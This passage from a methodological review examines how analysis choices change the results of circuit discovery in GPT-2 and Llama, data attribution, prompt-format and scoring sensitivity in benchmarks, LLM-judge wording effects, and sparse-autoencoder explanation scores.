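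Two other circuits were sensitive to the ablation method. One completes documentation for Python functions in a four-layer model, and it did much better when Miller and colleagues ablated edges with averages than with resampling. The other recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, and its accuracy fell to 0% under resampling, well below the 33% expected from guessing. The replacement activations came from an athlete in a different sport, so they pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer, whereas ablating the whole model with averages left it at chance. The original researchers had only wanted to find where recall happens, so the low score doesn't refute their claim.

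The retest weakens the 87% figure more than it weakens the account of how GPT-2 small completes the name. Wang and colleagues also had evidence for that account that did not depend on an ablation. If the model looks for the repeated name, mentioning Mary a second time should confuse it. Adding a sentence that mentioned Mary again raised the share of prompts where the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%, while a similar sentence that mentioned John again lowered it to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

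### Different ablations answer different questions

Disagreement between two ablations need not mean that one is wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions of patching. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run and tests whether a component is necessary. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run and tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose the output depends on components A and B:

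| How A and B combine | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | Breaks the behaviour | Has no effect |
| Either is enough | Has no effect | Restores the behaviour |

An analyst who used only one direction would miss A in one of the two cases. The name movers and their backups roughly resemble the second case, which is why knocking out the name movers had so little effect. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score responses during training, offers noising, denoising and zero ablation as separate modes and lists a different quantity for each.

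The replacement value can also change what a patching experiment measures. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program rather than trained. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input of a given length. The edge appears unnecessary under resampling, which leaves that information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Three automatic methods for finding circuits, all based on resampling, perfectly recovered the correct circuit as defined by resampling but failed to recover the one defined by zero ablation. Even though the program was fully known, the correct circuit depended on whether working out positions was counted as part of the task.

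Similarly, in GPT-2 small, zero ablation tests for everything the model needs to complete the sentence, including whatever makes it predict a name. Replacing activations with their average over sentences with other names preserves the information that a name comes next, so it tests only how the model picks the right one. Both tests are reasonable, and a paper can state which one it uses.

This reply explains only some of the disagreements. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness kept rising as they used more prompts to compute the average activations, so the scores from fewer prompts had not converged. The wrong sign for head 0.10 also looks like an error, since separate evidence shows what the head does. Before attributing a disagreement to different questions, an analyst should be able to say what the two questions are.

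### Tracing predictions to training data

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a prediction. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, tested several methods on image and text models, varying one or two settings at a time. One popular family, influence functions, gives training example i the score

−∇f^T (H + λI)^(−1) ∇L_i,

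where ∇f is the gradient of the model's output on the test example, ∇L_i is the gradient of the loss on the training example, H is a matrix of the loss's curvatures, and λ is the regularisation strength. Without λ, the inverse may not exist. But λ also controls how much the flat directions of the loss count. A direction with curvature 0.0001 gets a weight of 5,000 when λ is 0.0001 and a weight of 99 when λ is 0.01, while a direction with curvature 1 keeps a weight of about 1 in both cases.

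To check the scores, the researchers retrained each model on 50 random subsets of its training data. They then measured the rank correlation between the summed scores of the examples in each subset and the retrained models' outputs. Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled this correlation for one version of influence functions. Most of the other methods were also sensitive to at least one setting. Benchmarks largely use the settings from each method's original paper, so a method's low rank may partly reflect a poor default.

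The best settings did not transfer between tasks. The checkpoint after five passes through the training data worked best for a small network that reads handwritten digits, but poorly for a ResNet that classifies photographs. Later checkpoints sometimes gave worse results, which the researchers could not explain. The best λ differed between tasks, probably in part because its effect depends on the network's curvatures. But setting λ at a fixed percentile of the curvatures did not work consistently either.

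Searching for the best λ is expensive, because every check requires retrained models. The researchers therefore derived a condition under which increasing λ still improves a closely related correlation. One side of the condition needs only the trained model:

ξ = t₂ / √(t₁t₃), where t_k = ∇f^T (F + λI)^(−k) F ∇f,

and F is an approximation to H built from the training gradients. This quantity lies between 0 and 1 and rises steeply over a narrow range of λ. The other side still needs retrained models, so they replaced it with a constant and chose the λ that brings the average ξ closest to 0.5. In tests on four combinations of model and data, this λ generally did much better than no regularisation and was often close to the best value. The constant comes from experience with these experiments and not from the theorem, although 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well.

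### Interactions between settings

Varying one choice at a time can show that it matters at particular values of the other choices, but its effect may differ at other values. TRAK, another data-attribution method, saves computation by compressing the gradients to fewer dimensions. Its developers found that keeping more dimensions made the results worse. Wang, Deng and colleagues varied the number of dimensions and the regularisation strength λ together, which largely explained this result. A high number of dimensions did badly with little regularisation but gave the best results with a well-chosen λ. The original finding was correct for the λ used, but it is misleading as general advice.

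Zhang and Nanda's results also show an interaction between the metric and the corruption method. When the prompt is corrupted by replacement, switching from logit difference to probability means head 11.10 is no longer detected. Under noise, the same switch keeps 11.10 but misses 8.10 and 9.9, and adds 0.10 with the wrong sign. An analyst who used only replacement would have concluded that probability is slightly less sensitive than logit difference, and would have missed the more serious problem under noise.

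Miller and colleagues list options for their six choices that make 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 384 combinations, though some make no sense, such as repairing a corrupted run with zeros. Changing one choice at a time from a single starting point would test only 12 of them. Such a study also can't estimate how often defensible analyses disagree, because researchers usually vary the choices they already suspect matter. Estimating this requires a grid of many combinations, such as the one Mahale used for circuits in GPT-2.

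## One choice varied at a time: prompt format and answer scoring in benchmarks

Benchmark scores also depend on seemingly minor choices, such as the punctuation of the prompt. The two prompts below would come after the same instruction, such as one to say whether the passage mentions a time. They differ only in their separators and spacing.

```
Passage: The museum shuts at six. || Answer:
```

```
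Passage - The museum shuts at six.
Answer -
```

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that changing a prompt's format could move a language model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, though a person would find both versions equally easy (*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*).

### A grammar of prompt formats

Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar that generates prompt formats people might use. Each field in a prompt has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar can change the separator, the capitalisation of the descriptor, the spacing between fields and the numbering style in a list of options. It doesn't change the descriptor's wording, so all the formats for a task mean the same thing. The researchers tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification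 and multiple-choice tasks. For each task, they kept the solved examples and their order the same across formats. A task's spread is the highest accuracy under any format minus the lowest.

Testing hundreds of formats on every question is expensive, so their program, FormatSpread, searches for the extremes with a method called Thompson sampling:

1. For each format, keep a probability distribution over its accuracy, given its answers so far.
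2. Draw one value at random from each distribution, and test the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions.
3. Update that format's distribution, and repeat until half the budget is gone.
4. Spend the other half looking for the lowest accuracy in the same way.

The random draws can still select barely tested formats, but most of the budget goes to formats that are likely to be extreme. Searching 320 formats for GPT-3.5 cost less than $10 per task on average.

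The 76-point spread came from LLaMA-2-13B, and the largest for GPT-3.5 was 56 points. Typical spreads were much smaller, with a median of 7.5 points across models using 10 random formats per task and 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 using 320 formats per task. Trying more formats can only widen a spread, so GPT-3.5 was probably even less sensitive to format than these medians suggest. Larger models, more solved examples and instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) did not eliminate this sensitivity.

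Sclar and colleagues call the spread over 10 formats a lower bound, which is true for a fixed set of questions. For the wider population of similar questions, sampling error also inflates the estimate, because the highest and lowest of ten noisy scores differ even when all ten formats are equally good. With 1,000 questions, 50% accuracy and independent errors, the expected difference is about 5 points. The real bias is smaller because a model gives many of the same answers under every format. Still, a spread of 7.5 points is much weaker evidence of sensitivity to format than a spread of 50 points.

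The format also affected which model scored higher. In 14% of cases where LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points under one format, it trailed by at least 2 points under a second format. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so using the same format for every model does not make a comparison fair.

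### Many templates in place of one

Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores across formats. In a large study, Mizrahi et al. (2024) paraphrased the instructions and found that both accuracy and model rankings changed with the paraphrase. They recommend evaluating with many prompts by default.

A range grows with the number of prompts someone tries. PromptEval (Polo et al., 2024) estimates the whole distribution of a model's accuracy across prompts with less computation than a full evaluation with each one. A developer can then find the median, or the score that the model exceeds under 95% of prompts, and neither grows just because someone tries more prompts. But the distribution still depends on which prompts people chose to write, and averaging over it can hide a reversal, as it did in Li and Ni's comparison of Llama and Qwen. The distribution also doesn't explain why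 the scores differ.

### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring rule

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of the variation comes from how benchmarks score answers. Many multiple-choice benchmarks use log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the options and counts the most probable one as its answer, regardless of what the model would write. Sclar and colleagues used a version of this method for their main results.

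In an invented example, the correct option is B. Under one template, the model is about to reply with a single letter and gives B a probability of 90%. Under another, it is about to write "The correct answer is B", so it gives "The" 97%, and the four letters share the remaining 3%, with 1% for A and 0.8% for B. The program records A, although the model would have written B. Exact matching can fail similarly if the model writes "six o'clock" and the answer key has "6 pm".

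Hua and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks, with 12 paraphrased templates for each. The models always output the most probable next token. The researchers scored the responses with each benchmark's usual rule, where one existed, and also with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the correct answer and the model's response and judged whether the response matched the answer.

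On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, it averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so log-likelihood scoring had missed answers that the model could write correctly. LLaMA-2-13B's 76-point spread may have a similar cause, since its worst format cannot have scored above 24%. Sclar and colleagues also tried exact matching and found even larger spreads, but Hua and colleagues criticise that kind of scoring too.

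The next table shows how consistently each method ranked the models. The figures are rank correlations averaged over all pairs of templates, and 1 means every template gave the same order.

| Benchmark | Usual rule | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | Not tested |
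| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The first two columns of figures give the fairest comparison because they cover the same models. For the three multiple-choice benchmarks at the top, those are the four open models. Adding three stronger commercial models makes the order more stable, partly because strong models are easy to rank above weak ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the order of the four open models still changed a lot between templates. This may be because their scores are so close that a few different answers reorder them.

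Scoring can be stable without a judge. On the MATH benchmark, the usual scoring rule simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, and it was as stable as the judge.

Hua and colleagues also asked people to grade one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all correct or all incorrect. For the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the model was right, so the scoring rule does not explain all the sensitivity. The share of individual answers that changed could be much smaller than 27%. If each answer had an independent 2.6% chance of differing from the usual result, about 27% of questions would have at least one such answer among the 12. The share of questions with consistent grades ranged from 88% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, to 52% on GPQA Diamond.

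The experiment supports Hua and colleagues' claim about the models they tested, but it is weaker evidence about Sclar and colleagues' results. Four of the six models in Sclar and colleagues' study had no instruction tuning. That study also varied the punctuation around solved examples, whereas Hua and colleagues paraphrased instructions. Models without instruction tuning may really be more sensitive to the prompt.

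The judge also contributed some of the variation. When Gemini 2.0 Flash graded its own answers to ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation across templates was 2.0 points, compared with 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini graded them. For the other six models, the two judges gave nearly the same results.

### Rewording the judge's instruction

Hua and colleagues compared two judges but did not test whether rewording the judge's instruction would change the results. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested this on 25 judges, using 880 items that people had already labelled. For example, two wordings of the fact-checking instruction are "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Each judge assessed an item under two wordings and also repeated the assessment with identical wording. The effect of rewording is the agreement between wordings minus the agreement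 between identical repeats, so that random variation in the judge's output does not count as sensitivity to wording.

Suppose the judge gives verdict k with probability p_k under one wording and q_k under the other. The two wordings agree with probability Σ p_k q_k, and identical repeats agree with an average probability of ½ Σ (p_k² + q_k²). The difference is

−½ Σ (p_k − q_k)².

A judge that always answers yes under one wording and no under the other scores −1 on that item. A noisier judge that goes from 70% yes to 30% yes scores only −0.16, although its usual verdict has also reversed. Noise can therefore make a judge look insensitive to wording, so Bellibatlu and colleagues leave out any result where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time. The averages for the remaining judges were:

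| Judge's task | Possible verdicts | Change in agreement after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | Yes or no | −5.7 points |
| Choose the response people preferred | A or B | −4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | −3.4 points |

Much of the large effect on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to be inconsistent. When the researchers grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell to 7.4 points. Most of the disagreements on the full scale were between neighbouring ratings. Seven of the 25 judges came from one company, so the researchers also corrected for similarity between judges from the same company. After this correction, only the losses for coherence and truth were clearly above 2 points, the smallest loss the researchers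 considered important. They chose that threshold after seeing the first judge's results.

The software that runs a judge can change the estimate too. Through the ordinary programming interface, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when the wording was identical, and 79.2% of the time after rewording. When it ran in batches of 50 items inside an agent harness, a program that passes tasks to a model and manages its work, agreement fell to 68.4% with identical wording and 56.0% after rewording. The measured effect of rewording shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points, although the judge had become less consistent in both conditions.

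Nobody independently checked whether the paired instructions in JudgeSense ask for exactly the same judgement, and a judge might reasonably treat "accurate" as a slightly different standard from "factually correct". The researchers withdrew an earlier version after reviewers found serious flaws. For instance, the correct candidate always came first in its two-candidate comparisons, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. The rebuilt benchmark presents each pair of candidates in both orders.

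*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two OpenAI models as judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, while JudgeSense includes none. Each judge compared two responses to each of 10 questions, 20 times under each of two instructions. The majority verdict changed with the instruction in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Some of these changes could be due to chance. If a judge prefers one response 55% of the time, two batches of 20 comparisons with the same instruction will have opposite majorities about 29% of the time. The second instruction also asked for step-by-step assessment, so it changed more than the wording.

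Yagubyan repeated comparisons with the same instruction, which roughly indicates the noise. Over 29 questions, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority at a decoding temperature of 1. At temperature 0, the figure was 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining changes to small numerical differences in OpenAI's systems, but the order of the responses could explain some of them if it also varied at random, as in the main experiment. The responses were deliberately close in quality, so judges would probably be more consistent on a typical benchmark.

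Neither study overturns Hua and colleagues' conclusion. Their judge was given the correct answer and only had to recognise a match, which is probably easier than deciding whether a statement is true or rating a summary. Changes in individual verdicts can also cancel out in an average score. The risk is greater when a judge has no answer key, as in tests of whether an attack on a model has succeeded. Hua and colleagues could test their remedy directly by having the same judge regrade the same responses under several instructions.

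### Current models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest at 92.4%.

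Part of this drop comes from the all-or-nothing scoring. Even if wording has no effect, a model with an independent 97% chance of answering correctly each time gets all four answers right only 89% of the time. The variants may also differ in more than wording, since Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that they change the wording, objects or layout. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so many failures may come from misreading a picture. Kelly and colleagues also selected starting questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, which makes failures more common than on a random sample of easy questions. The exam is good evidence that current models are not fully reliable on easy tasks, but it does not measure sensitivity to format.

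Rewording some questions has little or no effect on models' answers. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares nine models with people who answered surveys. Eight of the models always gave the same answer when a question about values was paraphrased, whereas people did so about 85% of the time. For a model meant to stand in for survey respondents, this much consistency is an error. The order of the answer options affected some models more than others. Reversing it on a question about attention to politics changed the share choosing one answer by 10.6 points for Mistral, 4.4 points for people, and half a point or less for three other models.

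The choice of harness can affect a score far more than punctuation does. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the harness of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, and 99.9% with OpenAI's. A harness can change what a model can do, for example by giving it tools or a memory. The two scores are therefore better read as results for two different systems than as estimates of one ability, and a report should name the harness along with the model.

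### Separating the model, the scoring rule and the judge

For the instruction-tuned models that Hua and colleagues tested, the scoring rule caused most of the very large swings on multiple-choice questions. Human grading shows that the models themselves caused a smaller part. How much a judge adds to the swings depends on its task, and five-point ratings without an answer key are especially sensitive. For the older models that Sclar and colleagues studied, it is still unclear how much came from the scoring and how much from the models, because both scoring rules in that study could have produced large swings.

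An experiment could separate these sources by reusing the same responses:

1. Generate several responses to each question under each template. Save the text and the probabilities that log-likelihood scoring needs.
2. Score the saved material with each rule.
3. Have the judge grade each saved response several times under several wordings of its instruction.
4. Have people grade a sample of the responses without seeing which template produced them.

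If human grades differ more between templates than between repeats of the same template, the model is sensitive to the template. The repeats are necessary because seeds and decoding temperature can also change scores, as later tests of reasoning models showed. If scores differ between templates under one scoring rule but the human grades don't, the rule caused the difference. If rewording the judge's instruction changes its verdict on the same saved response more than repeating the identical instruction does, the judge is sensitive to wording.

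Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, offer a statistical model for the judge's part of this experiment. It gives each response j a hidden quality θ_j, and assumes that a judge with instruction p gives it a rating of at least k with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−α_p(θ_j − β_pk))).

The threshold β_pk measures how strict the judge is under that instruction, and α_p measures how sharply it distinguishes better responses from worse ones. With α_p = 2 and a response of quality 0.8, raising the threshold for a rating of 4 from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers the chance of getting at least a 4 from 65% to 40%. If the instruction makes the judge equally strict with every response, average ratings fall but the ranking of the models should change little. A lower α_p harms the comparison more, because the ratings then carry less information about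 quality.

The model applies only if all wordings measure the same quality. If one instruction leads the judge to reward accuracy and another leads it to reward style, no single θ_j describes both, and analysts should compare the rankings from each instruction directly. The full experiment also requires many model calls. With five templates, three responses per template, three judge instructions and two repeats, each question needs 15 responses and 90 verdicts, so evaluators may have to run it on a sample of the benchmark.

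## Many choices varied together: circuits and automatic feature explanations

A crossed design tests every combination of the available options. Suppose a researcher wants to know which layers of a model produce a behaviour. The researcher can replace activations with averages or with activations from other prompts, and can measure the output by logit difference or KL divergence. Suppose the late layers appear responsible only when the researcher uses activations from other prompts with KL divergence, while the other three combinations implicate the early layers. If the researcher starts with averages and logit difference and changes one choice at a time, the result is "early" every time, so neither choice seems to matter. A crossed design would reveal that the result can change, because it also tests activations from other prompts with KL divergence.

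### Measures of overlap and disagreement

The Jaccard overlap of two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges across both. If one circuit has edges A, B, C and D and the other has C, D, E and F, they share two of six edges, so their overlap is 0.33. The measure also depends on the circuits' sizes. When a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 1,000-edge circuit, the overlap is only 0.01, even though the two are consistent.

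For scores, analysts can estimate variance components. They treat each score as an overall average plus separate shifts for its sources, such as the feature measured and the texts used to test it, and estimate how much each shift varies. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between the things measured:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within).

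If the variance between features is 0.03 and the variance within a feature across conditions is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. With an ICC near zero, a feature's score in one condition barely predicts its score in another.

### Circuit discovery as estimation

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate. For one edge and one pair of clean and corrupted prompts, the effect is the change in the output when the edge carries its value from the corrupted prompt. The estimand is the average effect over all relevant pairs. The analyst estimates it by averaging over a sample of pairs, then applies a selection rule that keeps the edges with large estimates.

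In GPT-2 small, an edge's exact effect varied from prompt to prompt, both on the name-completion task and on a task in which the model completes a date range with a later year. The standard deviation was often close to half the mean. Exact effects take too long to compute for large models, so researchers often estimate them with edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the output. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

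An average can be reliable even when prompts vary. With 100 independent prompts and a standard deviation of half the mean, the standard error is only 5% of the mean. But the selection rule turns small errors into all-or-nothing differences. If two edges have true averages of 0.50 and 0.51 and the circuit has room for one, a slightly different sample can change which one is selected.

To see how much the circuits depend on the sample, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples, which reuse the original prompts by drawing from them with replacement, and repeated the whole search on each. The search used EAP-IG, which averages gradients along a path as integrated gradients does. These are the average overlaps between pairs of circuits:

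| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Later year | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

GPT-2's circuit for that task had only one edge, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The low scores also need caution, because the Llama circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about two thirds of the name-completion prompts and at least three quarters of the subject-verb agreement prompts. Low overlap between circuits that fail to reproduce the behaviour is good evidence against the search method, but weak evidence that the model lacks a stable mechanism.

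When the researchers generated new datasets instead of resampling the old one, the average overlap rose from 0.56 to 0.79. They suggest the general mechanism is fairly robust to such changes. But a new sample of the same size should vary about as much as a bootstrap sample does, so the two experiments probably differed in some other way. The error rates on name completion are further evidence of this, since Llama-3.2-1B's circuits failed to match the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment and on 15% with new datasets.

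The researchers also compared seven variants of the method, which differ in how they approximate effects, combine them or replace activations. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the overlap with a representative "median" circuit fell to 0.071 on name completion and 0.086 on the year task. These circuits were tiny, and their sizes imply one shared edge out of 14 and three out of 35, respectively. In GPT-2 small, three variants found the same 20 edges for name completion, while another found five edges, only one of which was among those 20.

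An even lower overlap, 0.016, comes from comparing a 7-edge circuit with a 448-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B. The overlap has this value only if the two circuits share seven edges, so the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. The low figure therefore reflects their difference in size rather than a disagreement about which edges matter most.

In their crossed experiment, Méloux and colleagues varied resampling, approximation, aggregation, intervention and pruning together for the year task in GPT-2 small. Across 330 circuits, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges (1.4%) appeared, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of circuits. The choices therefore changed the circuit a great deal, but only within this small set of edges.

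### A grid of 18,480 analyses

Mahale's multiverse analysis of GPT-2 small crossed seven choices on the name-completion task and followed each combination through to a written claim. Seven search objectives, 22 valid pairings of an ablation method with a way of corrupting the prompt, two prompt variants and five seeds gave 1,540 searches. Four evaluation metrics and three thresholds then determined how many edges to keep, for a pre-registered total of 18,480 analyses. Searches with one of the objectives crashed every time, leaving 15,840 analyses. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 produced a claim.

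A fixed program matched each circuit to a claim about where the behaviour is (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves (sparse, moderate or distributed). The wording of the claims follows the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires, because Mahale wanted to know whether circuit evidence is stable enough to file.

The flip rate F is the probability that two analyses picked at random give different claims. N analyses form N(N − 1) ordered pairs. If n_c of the analyses give claim c, then n_c(n_c − 1) of those pairs agree on it, so

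F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

If six of ten analyses give "early" and four give "late", 30 + 12 = 42 of the 90 ordered pairs agree. The other 48 disagree, so F, the share of pairs that disagree, is 53%. In Mahale's grid F was 73.2%. Nine equally common claims would have given about 89%.

The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the analyses, and "late layers, sparse" came second with 28.5%. Mahale calls these claims contradictory, but they also describe circuits of different sizes. By Mahale's counts, 84% of the distributed circuits pointed to early layers, and 74% of the sparse ones pointed to late layers. A sparse circuit keeps only the highest-ranked connections, while a distributed one includes much of the model, so the two claims may partly answer different questions.

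Mahale also calculated how much disagreement would remain if every analyst made one of the choices in the same way.

| Choice held constant | Remaining flip rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% | 13.8 points |
| Ablation method | 70.1% | 3.0 points |
| Search objective | 70.2% | 3.0 points |
| Threshold | 70.7% | 2.5 points |
| Corruption method | 70.9% | 2.2 points |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% | 0.8 points |
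| Seed | 73.1% | 0.1 points |

The seed selects the prompts, so the usual remedy for noise, averaging over more samples, would barely help. This is compatible with the bootstrap overlap of 0.67 that Méloux and colleagues found for the same model and task. New prompts change some edges, but apparently not often enough to move a circuit into another layer band or size class.

Which choice matters most depends on the outcome being measured. When Mahale split the variance in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale) into components, the pairing of ablation and corruption methods accounted for 78.8%, the ablation method alone for 4.4% and the evaluation metric for 0.7%. The analysis gives no separate component for corruption, so the 78.8% may include corruption's own effect as well as its interaction with ablation. A regulator who relied on these figures would standardise the ablation method, which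 would leave most of the disagreement between claims in place.

### How circuit size distorts the comparisons

Mahale compared the circuits with random sets of edges of the same sizes. Across all sizes, the random circuits had a lower flip rate (67.7%) than the real ones (73.2%), which made the search look less consistent than chance. Among pairs of equal size, however, the random circuits had a higher flip rate (42.3%) than the real ones (27.5%).

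| Edges in circuit | Analyses | Flip rate, real circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

A random set of 1,000 or more edges touches every component in the model, so all such sets get the same claim. This agreement lowers the random circuits' overall flip rate but doesn't make them informative. The equal-size average also hides that real circuits were more consistent than random ones up to 200 edges and less consistent from 500 to 2,000. The largest circuits never disagree and supply about 40% of the equal-size pairs, which lowers the equal-size flip rate to 27.5%. Among circuits of up to 2,000 edges, that rate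 works out to about 45%.

Size also explains much of the low median overlap between circuits (4%). By the table's counts, one circuit has at least 25 times as many edges as the other in 47% of all pairs. Such a pair cannot overlap by more than 4%, even if the larger circuit contains the smaller one. The median is therefore poor evidence that the searches found almost entirely different edges.

The study has other limits besides covering one small model and one task. The threshold rule discarded 52% of the analyses, including 78% of those that used sufficiency (how well the circuit works alone) but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness (how much the model loses without the circuit). Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the remaining analyses, up from 25% before. A third of the claims came from 10-edge circuits, the smallest in the grid. These circuits were right on only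 about 51% of prompts, so an analyst who checked their accuracy would be unlikely to defend a claim based on them.

Mahale chose the claim categories but fixed them before the run. Nine other ways of dividing circuits by size gave flip rates between 70% and 77%, and dropping size from the claim gave 57%. When Mahale dropped size from the claim and compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. The 27% figure is the better estimate of how often defensible analyses conflict about location, and it is high enough to make any single analysis weak evidence.

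### Scores for automatic explanations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label. In automatic interpretation, a language model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and describes what they have in common, and a second model call tests the description. Researchers use the resulting scores to compare SAE designs. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the scores are stable enough for this comparison.

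They used four metrics. Simulation measures how well a model can predict the feature's activations from the description. Detection measures how well the model can pick out the texts that activate the feature. Fuzzing measures how well the model can judge whether marked words in a text fit the description. Purity measures whether the texts with the strongest activations express the described concept.

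The study changed one part of the procedure at a time for about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. It used four text corpora, five random draws of ten texts from the 100 that activated a feature most, two models to write the explanations, and three paraphrases of each explanation. The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
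|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explaining model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation changed the scores little except under fuzzing, but drawing new texts changed them almost completely. (Estimates just below zero mean that the data show no lasting differences between features.) For one Pythia feature, five draws led to nearly identical explanations, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The test texts must have caused most of that change, and an analyst who checked only whether the explanations agreed would have missed it.

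In Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across draws. If the errors were independent across features, they would mostly cancel in an average over 239 features, and that average would vary by only about 0.02. The variation may therefore not be ordinary sampling noise. Something probably affected many features at once within a draw, such as a shared set of test texts. The cause is unknown, so the size of the draw effect may not carry over to other implementations.

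The researchers then estimated variance components for these four sources and for SAE design, using three designs for each model. The draw accounted for 47% to 63% of the variance in simulation and purity, and the corpus for 46% to 60% in detection. SAE design accounted for at most 3% in seven of the eight combinations of model and metric. In the eighth, detection on Apertus, it accounted for 15%, more than the explaining model or the paraphrase. These percentages add up to about 100 and include no share for differences between features, so they only compare the five sources with each other. The experiments also tested only some combinations of the choices, so the analysis cannot show how the choices interact.

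Most of this instability affects single features. A comparison of designs averages over hundreds of features, which removes much of the independent noise, so the results are more damaging to studies that pick out the best-explained features. Under a new draw, the ten highest-scoring features on simulation, detection or purity overlapped with the previous ten about as much as random choices would, or less. But an average that moves by 0.6 between draws can also hide a difference between designs. The largest gap between two designs on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations, on simulation, and the same two designs hardly differed on fuzzing.

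A low ICC across corpora may reflect real differences between the texts. A feature that responds to brackets in Python code may be easy to explain from a collection of code and barely active on Wikipedia, so different scores on the two would be correct. Van der Ben and colleagues reply that the top ten features on simulation overlapped less than expected by chance even between the Pile and C4, which they treat as similar collections of web text. This is good evidence that some of the variation is noise, but some may still be real, since the Pile also contains court opinions and code.

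### Features that change with the seed

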